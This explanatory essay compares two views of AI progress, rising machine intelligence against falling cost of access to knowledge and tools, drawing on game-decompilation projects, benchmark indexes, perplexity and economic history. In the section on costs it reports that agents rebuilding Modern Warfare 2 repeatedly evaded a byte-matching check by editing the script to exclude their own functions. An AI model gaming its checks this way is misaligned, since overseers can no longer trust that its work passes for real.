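# Is AI Progress Rising Machine Intelligence or Falling Cost of Access to Capabilities?

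## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more each year, and people who follow the field explain this in two ways. The intelligence account is the view that AI progress is mainly a rise in what machines can work out for themselves. The access account is the view that it is mainly a fall in the money and effort needed to obtain knowledge, skills and tools. A capability is a kind of task that a system can do at a stated level of reliability, and both sides agree that capabilities have grown. Their disagreement about what that growth consists of matters most for forecasts of what happens when AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

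### A game rebuilt in a week

Programmers write a video game as source code, which is readable text, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. The studio sells the machine code and keeps the source code, so hobbyists who want to study or modify an old game work backwards from the machine code. In matching decompilation, the strictest form of this work, they write new source code one function (a small self-contained piece of the program) at a time, until it compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original.

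On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, the website that tracked these projects, announced that it was shutting down its public index. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take a group of active contributors years, and that AI had broken the community side of the work. Volunteers spent six years or more on the GameCube game Super Smash Bros. Melee, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at the end, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled after over six years*. One enthusiast, Aditya Singh, rebuilt a debug version of Resident Evil 4, also for the GameCube, in under seven days. It has more than 523,000 lines of code. Singh used agents, which are AI models that repeatedly issue commands to other software and read the results. The Russian-language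 report *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* (playground.ru) adds that the agents ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 almost without a break and needed no step-by-step goals, though Singh occasionally had to restart the software because it leaked memory.

Someone who holds the intelligence account will point to what the agents did when the bytes did not match. The original studio had used old compilers that had their own ways of doing things such as assigning variables to the processor's registers. The agents rebuilt one of these compilers, from 1999, added probes to its register-assignment routines, and built a working model of a second. A good engineer would study an undocumented machine in roughly the same way, by guessing how it works, building an instrument, and testing the guess. Encounter's own explanation also starts with the models,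 which in Encounter's experience had become much better at following complex instructions and cross-referencing scattered material.

The same week can also be read as a gain in access, in which an existing craft became accessible enough for one person to apply to a whole game. Hobbyists had spent years building tools and working out techniques. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* recounts that when models released earlier in 2026 handled those tools without instructions, Encounter concluded that AI companies were training on matching decompilation. Singh also had a symbol file from the original developers that preserved the function names, which helped substantially, according to the playground.ru report. Singh was recovering a program that Capcom's programmers had already written, and could use a compiler to check whether each attempt was right.

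Journalists covering the boom give both explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* credits models that keep better track of long tasks and a new toolkit, Reverse Engineer Anything, which connects analysis programs that developers previously had to coordinate by hand.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which the writer Magnus Vinding splits into two meanings. Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive abilities, the everyday sense, which people associate with IQ. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Intelligence 1 is part of Intelligence 2, since reasoning well helps with most goals, but building a skyscraper or sending a spacecraft to the Moon also takes more than cognitive ability. Vinding describes two rival models of growth that differ on how much more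 is needed. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to technological progress, while in the other there are many bottlenecks of similar importance.

Tools raise Intelligence 2 because they take over part of a task. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet can get through accounts that would be too much to do with a pencil, without being any cleverer. Institutions have the same effect on groups. They divide labour, keep records of what worked and catch errors that one person would miss, so a group can reach goals that no member could reach alone. The gains also build on each other. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (Vinding, 2017) gives an example in which better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials. In that exchange Vinding accepted the summary that people do "all the cool stuff only because of tools",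 but asked the critic for a quotation to support the further claim that Vinding thought innate differences in intelligence unimportant.

The same separation is possible for machines, at least sometimes. The developer Maurice Heumann spent three months having agents rebuild the 2009 shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, in the first month the agents produced very readable code that behaved wrongly, and a reviewing agent failed to stop it. Heumann then wrote a script that compared the bytes of each rebuilt function with those of the original. The cheaper models Haiku and Luna had given "extremely bad results" before the script, but with its feedback they became good enough to use. Heumann had not retrained them, so their Intelligence 1 stayed the same, while the Intelligence 2 of the models and script together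 went up.

Other cases are less clear, because training can store in the model knowledge that would otherwise be in a manual. Suppose a model operates a decompilation tool correctly without being given the documentation. This could count as a cognitive ability of the model, as it would for a human expert who had learned the tool, or as stored human know-how that the model makes easy to retrieve. Vinding's definitions do not decide between these descriptions, and much of the argument between the two accounts is about cases like this.

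### Making, running and testing a language model

Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of text and code. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the pretraining loss, the average over all positions of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69; at one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Most of the material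 is human writing, so a lower loss partly reflects how much of that writing the model has absorbed. It can also reflect more general procedures, since a model that can add will predict the last line of a sum better than one that has only memorised sums.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as a test that a program must pass. Unlike pretraining, RL does not require anyone to have written out a successful solution beforehand. Matching decompilation suits RL well because the grader can compare two strings of bytes, which takes little compute.

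Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters normally stay fixed, and the model produces one token at a time, each new token becoming part of the input for the next. Many models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and agents use more tokens to read files and tool output. So the same trained model can do well or badly on a task depending on how many tokens its user will pay for and what software it can call.

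Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a small benchmark of 60 functions. For each function, its software gathers the surrounding definitions, obtains a model's attempt at the source code, compiles it and compares the result with the target. Scores are comparable only if the models had the same tools and the same number of tries. They also depend on the choice of tasks. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, by Chris Lewis, a hobbyist who was decompiling the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2, reports that the model Opus 4.5 matched five of seven functions that a sister model, Sonnet 4.5, had found too difficult. That is decent evidence that Opus was the stronger model, but a poor guide to how either would do on an ordinary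 function, because the seven were all ones Sonnet had failed. Whatever the tasks, a score doesn't show whether a model recalled the solution or worked it out.

### Four costs

When people say that AI is getting cheaper, they may mean any of four things, and these can move in different directions.

The first is the price per token, what a provider charges for inference. It depends heavily on how the customer buys. Heumann estimated that the Modern Warfare 2 project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 to $250,000 at the metered rates that software developers pay, or about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions. The metered figure is roughly 30 to 40 cents per million tokens. The subscription figure is well over a hundred times lower for the same tokens from the same models. Providers also set prices for commercial reasons, so a price can fall even if the provider's own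 costs haven't.

The price of completing a task at a fixed standard also depends on how many tokens the job takes and how often the model fails. Suppose each attempt uses *n* tokens at price *c* per token and succeeds with probability *s*, attempts are independent, and spotting a failure costs next to nothing. The expected price of one success is then *cn*/*s*. A model at $1 per million tokens that needs two million tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $20 per success. A model at $5 per million that needs one million tokens and succeeds half the time costs $10 per success, half as much even though its tokens are five times as expensive. Encounter complained that the models of early 2026 cost too much per task for what they delivered, and later models lowered that cost partly by finishing sooner.

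The price per finished function depends on which standard defines "finished". At the end of Heumann's project, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Lewis points to a further standard, code that a person can read, and notes that byte-perfect but ugly code is of little use to someone who wants to understand the game. An access effect, the fall over time in the spending needed to reach a standard, is defined only when that standard is fixed. It is distinct from a performance effect, which is the rise over time in the performance that a fixed amount of spending buys.

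Another cost is that of training a model to a given standard. Its largest technical component is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. The developer pays this cost before the model has any customers and recovers it, if at all, over many users. Neither Singh nor Heumann had to train a model. The cost of training can rise while the price of a task falls, for example when a company chooses a small model that will be cheap to run and trains it for much longer than usual.

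Finally, getting a result takes human effort and expertise, which price lists don't include. Heumann had to work out why the early code was wrong, write the check, and stop the agents from evading it, which they repeatedly did by editing the script to exclude their own functions. Lewis wrote a program that picked the easiest remaining function, handed it to the model and moved on, and made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. Lewis observed that decompilation had usually depended on the time of a handful of experts, and that the limit would probably become computing power and access to the best models. Later figures are consistent with that expectation. Snowboard Kids 2 took just under two years, and Lewis then reported the full decompilation of the original Snowboard Kids in 84 days. The models had improved in the meantime, but Lewis could also apply everything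 learned from the first project, so the figures don't isolate the cause of the speedup.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both accounts can be partly true, and it is often easy to see both in a single project. The decompilation of Snowboard Kids 2 stalled at around 75% of the code, "perhaps for good", as Lewis wrote at the time in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. It was eventually finished, and a newer model, Codex 5.5, seemed the most effective on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest. But four other members of the Nintendo 64 decompilation community also made significant contributions, especially on those ten functions, and Lewis, in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, rated the community as more important than any model.

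So the dispute is over which of the two contributed more. Asking which was necessary doesn't settle it, because all of these results required compilers and human-written source code as well as a model able to use them. A better question is how much of the improvement in AI systems between two dates would remain if the models had stayed the same while tools, stored knowledge and prices improved, and how much would remain if only the models had improved. Even this question has no clear answer when the two interact, as when a better model gains more from a better check, or when better models write the next set of tools.

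## The case that machines are becoming more intelligent

### Cognitive ability as the limit on progress

The intelligence account predates any machine that could have supported it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make".

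Good's argument matters most if the quality of human thinking is the main limit on technology. A machine that thinks better than people would then raise that limit, and one that can improve its own thinking would keep raising it. Whether this self-improvement works depends on how much better a system gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

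Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to separate the possible answers. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The first self-sustaining pile, at Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, yet its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he doubts that anyone can yet calculate a *k* for thinking machines.

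If *k* is well below 1, self-improvement soon stalls. Someone who expects this might argue that most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of thinking return only log *w* units of improvement. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 units. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the next return to 6.915, and another round changes it by less than 0.00001. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI raises the growth of the world economy gradually, because any one system contributes little compared with billions of people.

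Yudkowsky defends a third possibility, that *k* is far above 1, partly by appealing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence do not seem to have become exponentially harder for evolution. Farming, science and computers also brought gains for centuries or decades, even though people could not use those gains to make their own brains bigger or faster, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary comparison is heavily oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection acting on brains, which may be a poor guide to engineers working on software.

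In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and growth accelerates unless improvement gets harder at least as fast as the effort grows.

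Vinding, a critic of this family of views, summarises it as Model 1, which measures progress by the share of human cognitive abilities at which machines outperform people. That share was zero in 1500 and small in 1950, when machines were starting to beat people at narrow tasks such as calculating digits of pi. In the model, human minds are the main limit on growth until machines surpass people at enough abilities. Machines then become the limit, and since they can keep improving, the economy might double in months or weeks. Model 1 treats individual cognitive ability, which Vinding calls Intelligence 1, as nearly all of Intelligence 2. Vinding counts Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as approximate examples of people who hold this view, but warns that so simple a model is nobody's exact view. The model also leaves out Yudkowsky's question about *k*. Thinking could be the main bottleneck and still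 have steeply falling returns.

### One scale for many tests

None of these arguments included a measure of machine ability. The modern version of the intelligence account has a candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that a single benchmark is useful only for a short time. It can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or between models that all score 100%, and models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index.

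They give each model a single number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. The expected score is 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it approaches 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones. The slope sets how quickly the score rises in between. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, since a model that can do one of them can probably do most.

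Suppose two invented models, Ash and Birch, have never taken the same test. Ash scored 73% on an easy test, and Birch scored 50% on a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the curve puts Ash 1 unit above the difficulty of the easy test and Birch level with the difficulty of the hard test. To compare them, we need to know how much harder the hard test is. We can work that out from a third model, Cedar, which took both. Cedar scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test, and 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder. With the easy test at 0, Ash is at 1, Cedar at 2 and Birch at 3. Birch is 2 units ahead of Ash despite its lower raw score, and the curve predicts that Birch would score 95% on the easy test and Ash 12% on the hard one.

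Real scores never agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either. Epoch AI sets both for the ECI by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

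According to Epoch AI, the best score on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out long intermediate working before they answer. The trend line runs from o1-mini, at 137, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162 in June 2026. The rate for models without this kind of reasoning was about 6 points a year. Extending the reasoning-model trend to mid-November 2026 gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record that month. Globaia, a site that charts the index, puts its score at 174, the top of that interval.

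A gain of 14 points is hard to picture, so Ho and colleagues related their ability numbers to time horizons, as measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The ability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, with a gain of 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold each year.

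It would be a mistake to read too much into how straight the line is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in cleverness as going from 85 to 100. The logistic formula determines what counts as an equal step in ability, so a different formula could turn the same scores into a curve, though the curve would still rise.

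### One ability or many

The intelligence account gains support from how well the scale works. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and chose it for simplicity. Yet on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Models also rank similarly on quite different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs of benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

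A model's results in mathematics help predict its results in programming, which suggests that its skills are related. Psychologists have long inferred a general factor in human intelligence from the same kind of correlation, and Epoch AI likens the ECI to an IQ test.

The inference is weaker for models. Part of the agreement reflects the passage of time, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes. Two benchmarks with results from 2023 to 2026 will rank models alike even if they have nothing else in common, and this probably also explains part of the match between ability numbers and time horizons.

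A simultaneous rise in scores across benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because it could happen in either of two worlds that Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one individually because customers want them all. The intelligence account fits the deep world better, while the contingent world, where developers pay for one skill after another, looks more like what the access account describes.

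Epoch AI looked for differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then looks for further sums that capture what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave its main benchmarks positive and fairly even weights, which is what a general ability would produce. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. This is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI says it is not very strong.

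### Better prediction of text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for something close to the deep world. He holds that pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that prompting, RL and other methods then draw out the model's latent abilities. He therefore treats log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss, as the number to track. OpenAI calculates it on text held back from training, and the published figures come from the company's internal codebase.

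The case for treating prediction as intelligence starts from its link with compression. If a model assigns probability *p* to a token, a suitable encoding can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a smaller file. Familiar phrases help only up to a point. To do much better on unseen program code, a model has to learn regularities in what the code does, such as how one part of a program constrains another.

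GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year before they moved to a model at about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token (its geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%.

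Researchers pushed down one number and got abilities that they had not designed individually. By Pachocki's account, it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. We would expect this pattern if one underlying ability were rising, but developers were also aiming their later training at mathematics and programming, which somewhat weakens the evidence.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity useful but questions how much it explains. Most things about these models improve over time, so perplexity and mathematical skill would tend to improve together even without a causal link. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, perplexity also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet their ECI scores are 126 and 153, a very large improvement for a measure of intelligence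 to miss. Perplexity also cannot show whether the later stages of training added ability or drew out what was already there.

Pachocki concedes that reasoning before answering greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki expects small gains near that floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Companies test on different text and split it into tokens differently, which makes their results hard to compare unless they cooperate. According to thezvi, Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and the same rules for splitting it, and reported 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, which it considered in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

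### Familiar tests and bigger budgets

A score can rise without the model becoming any better at working things out. The test answers may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have trained the model on similar tasks. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. A score can also rise because the model uses more computing per answer, which the user pays for.

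Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that, with reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at inference and reasoning before answering all arrived within a few months of each other. The three measures on which it found faster progress lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have deliberately sought improvement. It found no speedup on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, but a change there would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier results.

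Spending clearly affects test scores, but it does not explain all of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running Claude Fable 5 through another composite of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, cost $9,940, twice as much as running its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. The price per token had also doubled, so the extra money did not pay for longer answers. Later in the year, Fable 5.2 set its ECI record at lower prices than Fable 5, with input tokens at $8 per million instead of $10 and output tokens at $40 per million instead of $50.

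Defenders of the intelligence account can answer the worry about familiar tests by pointing to gains on new and unusual ones. Some gains are too big to attribute to better test-taking. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 reached 88% within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But developers have trained models hardest on mathematics. The open problems OpenAI used are better evidence on this point, because models could not have seen a published solution.

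Opus Magnum, a commercial puzzle game about building machines, is further from the usual test material. It became a benchmark in 2026, and thezvi's *AI #173* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did best, though no model solved all 36 puzzles. Those two also had the highest ECI scores of the models mentioned, as we would expect if performance depended on a general ability. The other results did not follow the ECI order, since Opus 4.8, with an ECI of 158, did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash at 154 and GLM 5.2 at 152.

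The result in robotics is more dramatic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which the company never explicitly trained the model. This is close to what we would expect to see in the deep world. But the model may have trained on related tasks, and the more than doubling of the score between neighbouring versions suggests that some relevant part of the training probably changed.

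Models have done worse on other new tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggled to. People of ordinary ability get better at a board game by playing it. A model with fixed parameters can carry what it learns from one game to the next only in notes and other text, and the models tested made poor use of these.

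## The case that knowledge and tools are becoming cheaper to obtain

People have kept much of what they learn in text for about five thousand years, and the access account starts from this written record. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (DeLong, 2026) describes language models as high-speed front-ends to five millennia of formula, habit and tradition. On that view, a model improves mainly by covering more of the record and making it easier to use. Arguments from the history of tools and from economics lead to similar conclusions, although their proponents disagree about what a machine could become.

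### A new way to reach old knowledge

When a chatbot helps someone write a cover letter for a job application, much of the help comes from other people. Thousands of earlier applicants wrote the letters the model learned from, and paid workers rated its output. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article in Science, uses this example to argue that large models, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and are not primarily intelligent agents. "Agent" here has an older and more demanding sense than it does in software, meaning something that perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world and sets itself new goals.

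The idea comes from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote the article with Gopnik, Henry Farrell and James Evans, explains the mechanism in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025). The model answers a prompt by sampling from the kind of text that tends to follow such prompts. Many prompts have never occurred before word for word, so the model has to treat different-looking prompts as similar. It can draft a letter to a zoo in Dundee because it pools that request with other letters, zoos and Scottish towns.

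Shalizi borrows a distinction from Jacques Barzun's 1959 book *The House of Intellect*. Intelligence belongs to one person and is lost when that person dies. Intellect is intelligence that people have stored and shared as symbols, rules and habits of reasoning. The alphabet, for example, took a series of intelligent acts to invent, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. A model could likewise make its users much more capable without being intelligent itself.

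The history of AI gives this view some support. Pioneers of the field expected to build orderly systems of symbols and rules, but the rapid progress of the past decade came from models that learned to imitate vast collections of text and images. As the literary scholar Ted Underwood points out, nobody had first discovered a core of intelligence that made the specific skills possible. But how a system learned something doesn't settle what it learned. Children pick up much of their language by imitation too, and Pachocki argued that a model can't imitate program code really well without learning what the code does.

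### What a summary keeps and what it loses

A library stores documents and helps people find them. Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which turn information into a new form that people can act on. A price, for example, condenses what many producers and buyers know into one number, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call this kind of summary a coarse-graining, a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep its key aspects. For example, grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago defined a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect the grain themselves. The grades made national trade much easier but discarded every difference within a grade. If wheat needed a quality score of 60 to count as the better grade, the owner of a grain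 elevator, where farmers' crops were stored, could buy one load at 70 and another at 54, mix them to get 62, and sell it all as the better grade after paying the second farmer for the worse. Elevator owners really did mix across grades, and the farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how.

A language model is a coarse-grained summary of its training text. Developers train it to do well on average, which means accepting worse performance in rare situations to get better performance in common ones. So we should expect models to be weakest where little has been written or the situation is new, and they may give no sign that anything is wrong. The poor results on EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, fit this. Fable 5.2's gains in robotics are harder to explain this way, since people have written comparatively little about how to steer two mechanical arms from camera images.

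On this view, models can do more than repeat what people have already written. Farrell and colleagues suggest that they could reveal connections between fields that no individual would see. An organisation can also do things that none of its members could do alone, and Shalizi retells an example from the early days of AI. By January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. They gave instruction cards to Simon's wife, the couple's three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students. Each person acted as one component of the program, and together they proved its theorems. The story can also support the opposing view, because a set of simple parts that prove theorems together is a fair description of an intelligent machine.

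### The same brains with better tools

Vinding's alternative to Model 1 is Model 2, in which progress comes from a growing network of people and tools, and individual cognitive ability is only one bottleneck among many. In 1500, the network included scientific instruments and tools for farming and mining. By 1950, it also included telephones, combustion engines and early computers. If every combustion engine had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people rebuilt them, however clever those people were. The network also improves itself, because people use the latest tools to make the next ones, and in this model AI joins a process that has been going on for centuries.

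Vinding argues that human brains don't seem to have become significantly bigger or more advanced over the past 20,000 years. Some earlier groups may even have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Yet people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. World output per person was only about 50 percent higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, but by 1950 it was more than ten times its 1500 level. If inborn talent stayed roughly constant, it can't explain this growth, so Vinding mainly credits tools and culture.

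This history is strong evidence that abilities can grow enormously without any rise in individual intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if intelligence did rise. If brains stayed the same throughout, we can't tell from the record how much an improvement would have added. The number of people also grew thousands of times over between 20,000 BC and 1500, so the total amount of human thinking rose even if no individual thought any better.

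Vinding responds to the missing comparison by arguing that computers have outperformed people at some mental tasks for decades, and that this has gradually contributed to progress. But calculating and storing facts may not be the abilities that matter most for invention.

### What it costs to find things out

Tools and shared knowledge could matter a great deal even if access to them isn't what holds people back. In *The Gifts of Athena*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2011) argues that access did matter in the Industrial Revolution, and that the modern growth of the West came from better access to technological ideas as well as from new ideas. Mokyr's subject is useful knowledge, which *The New Knowledge Economy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, divides into propositional knowledge of how nature works and prescriptive knowledge of how to use techniques. Knowing why chlorine whitens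 cloth is propositional, while instructions for bleaching it are prescriptive.

An access cost is what someone has to spend, in money, time or effort, to get knowledge that someone else already has. Mokyr thinks these costs determined how easily knowledge moved between scientists and manufacturers, and among people doing similar work. Postrel's *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* describes how people began to lower them in the late eighteenth century by surveying and cataloguing what craftsmen did. Handbooks, periodicals and Diderot's *Encyclopédie* served as "search engines" for anyone who wanted to improve a technique. Econlib's biography of Mokyr adds that a society's collective knowledge can grow greatly even if no individual knows more than their ancestors did, because people specialise and coordinate.

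Lewis remarked that decompilation had usually depended on the time of a handful of experts, which made the cost of access high. A language model can lower it, because someone who doesn't know a trade's vocabulary can describe the problem in ordinary words and get back a technique, often adapted to the case at hand. Easier access can also lead to new knowledge, even when it begins by spreading old knowledge. Mokyr considers the real puzzle to be why growth continued after about 1820, and part of the answer is that inventions whose details spread easily led to further inventions.

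### The price of a prediction

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, interpret machine intelligence as a drop in the cost of prediction. They start from the observation that technological revolutions tend to make some important activity cheap. Wladawsky-Berger (2017), discussing their argument, notes that the internet did this for communication and search. They use "prediction" to cover both forecasting the future and estimating any unknown fact that bears on a decision, such as which disease a patient has.

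When prediction gets cheaper, people use more of it. Suppose catching a disease early is worth $5,000 to a patient, and a perfectly accurate scan costs $200. Scanning someone is worthwhile only if their chance of having the disease is at least 4 percent, since 4 percent of $5,000 is $200. If the price falls to $20 with no change in accuracy, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent, and a doctor can justify scanning many more people.

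Human predictions also lose value, as human arithmetic did when calculating machines arrived. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to become more valuable, because more diagnoses mean more conversations about which risks and side effects a patient is willing to accept. They admit that the line between prediction and judgment isn't clear, and that people will turn some judgments into a series of predictions.

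*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) makes the distinction more precise. People exercise judgment when nobody can write the objective for a set of decisions in code. Better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less. People will also hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still thought that only people could weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. But an agent that spends days building software makes many small trade-offs, so people are already delegating part of that work.

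### What the arguments assume about machines

Shalizi takes the most restrictive view of machine minds. The 2025 essay denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or that they reason or plan. Shalizi argues that telling a model to act as an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and compares the fear that such models will grow into uncontrollable general intelligences to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do what human brains do, but they hold that adding data and computing power to present designs won't produce such a system.

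Vinding's argument would hold even if machines surpassed every human cognitive ability, because under Model 2 factories, energy and specialised equipment would still limit what anyone could achieve with them. A supporter of Model 2 can therefore accept that machines are becoming more intelligent and disagree only about how much follows from it.

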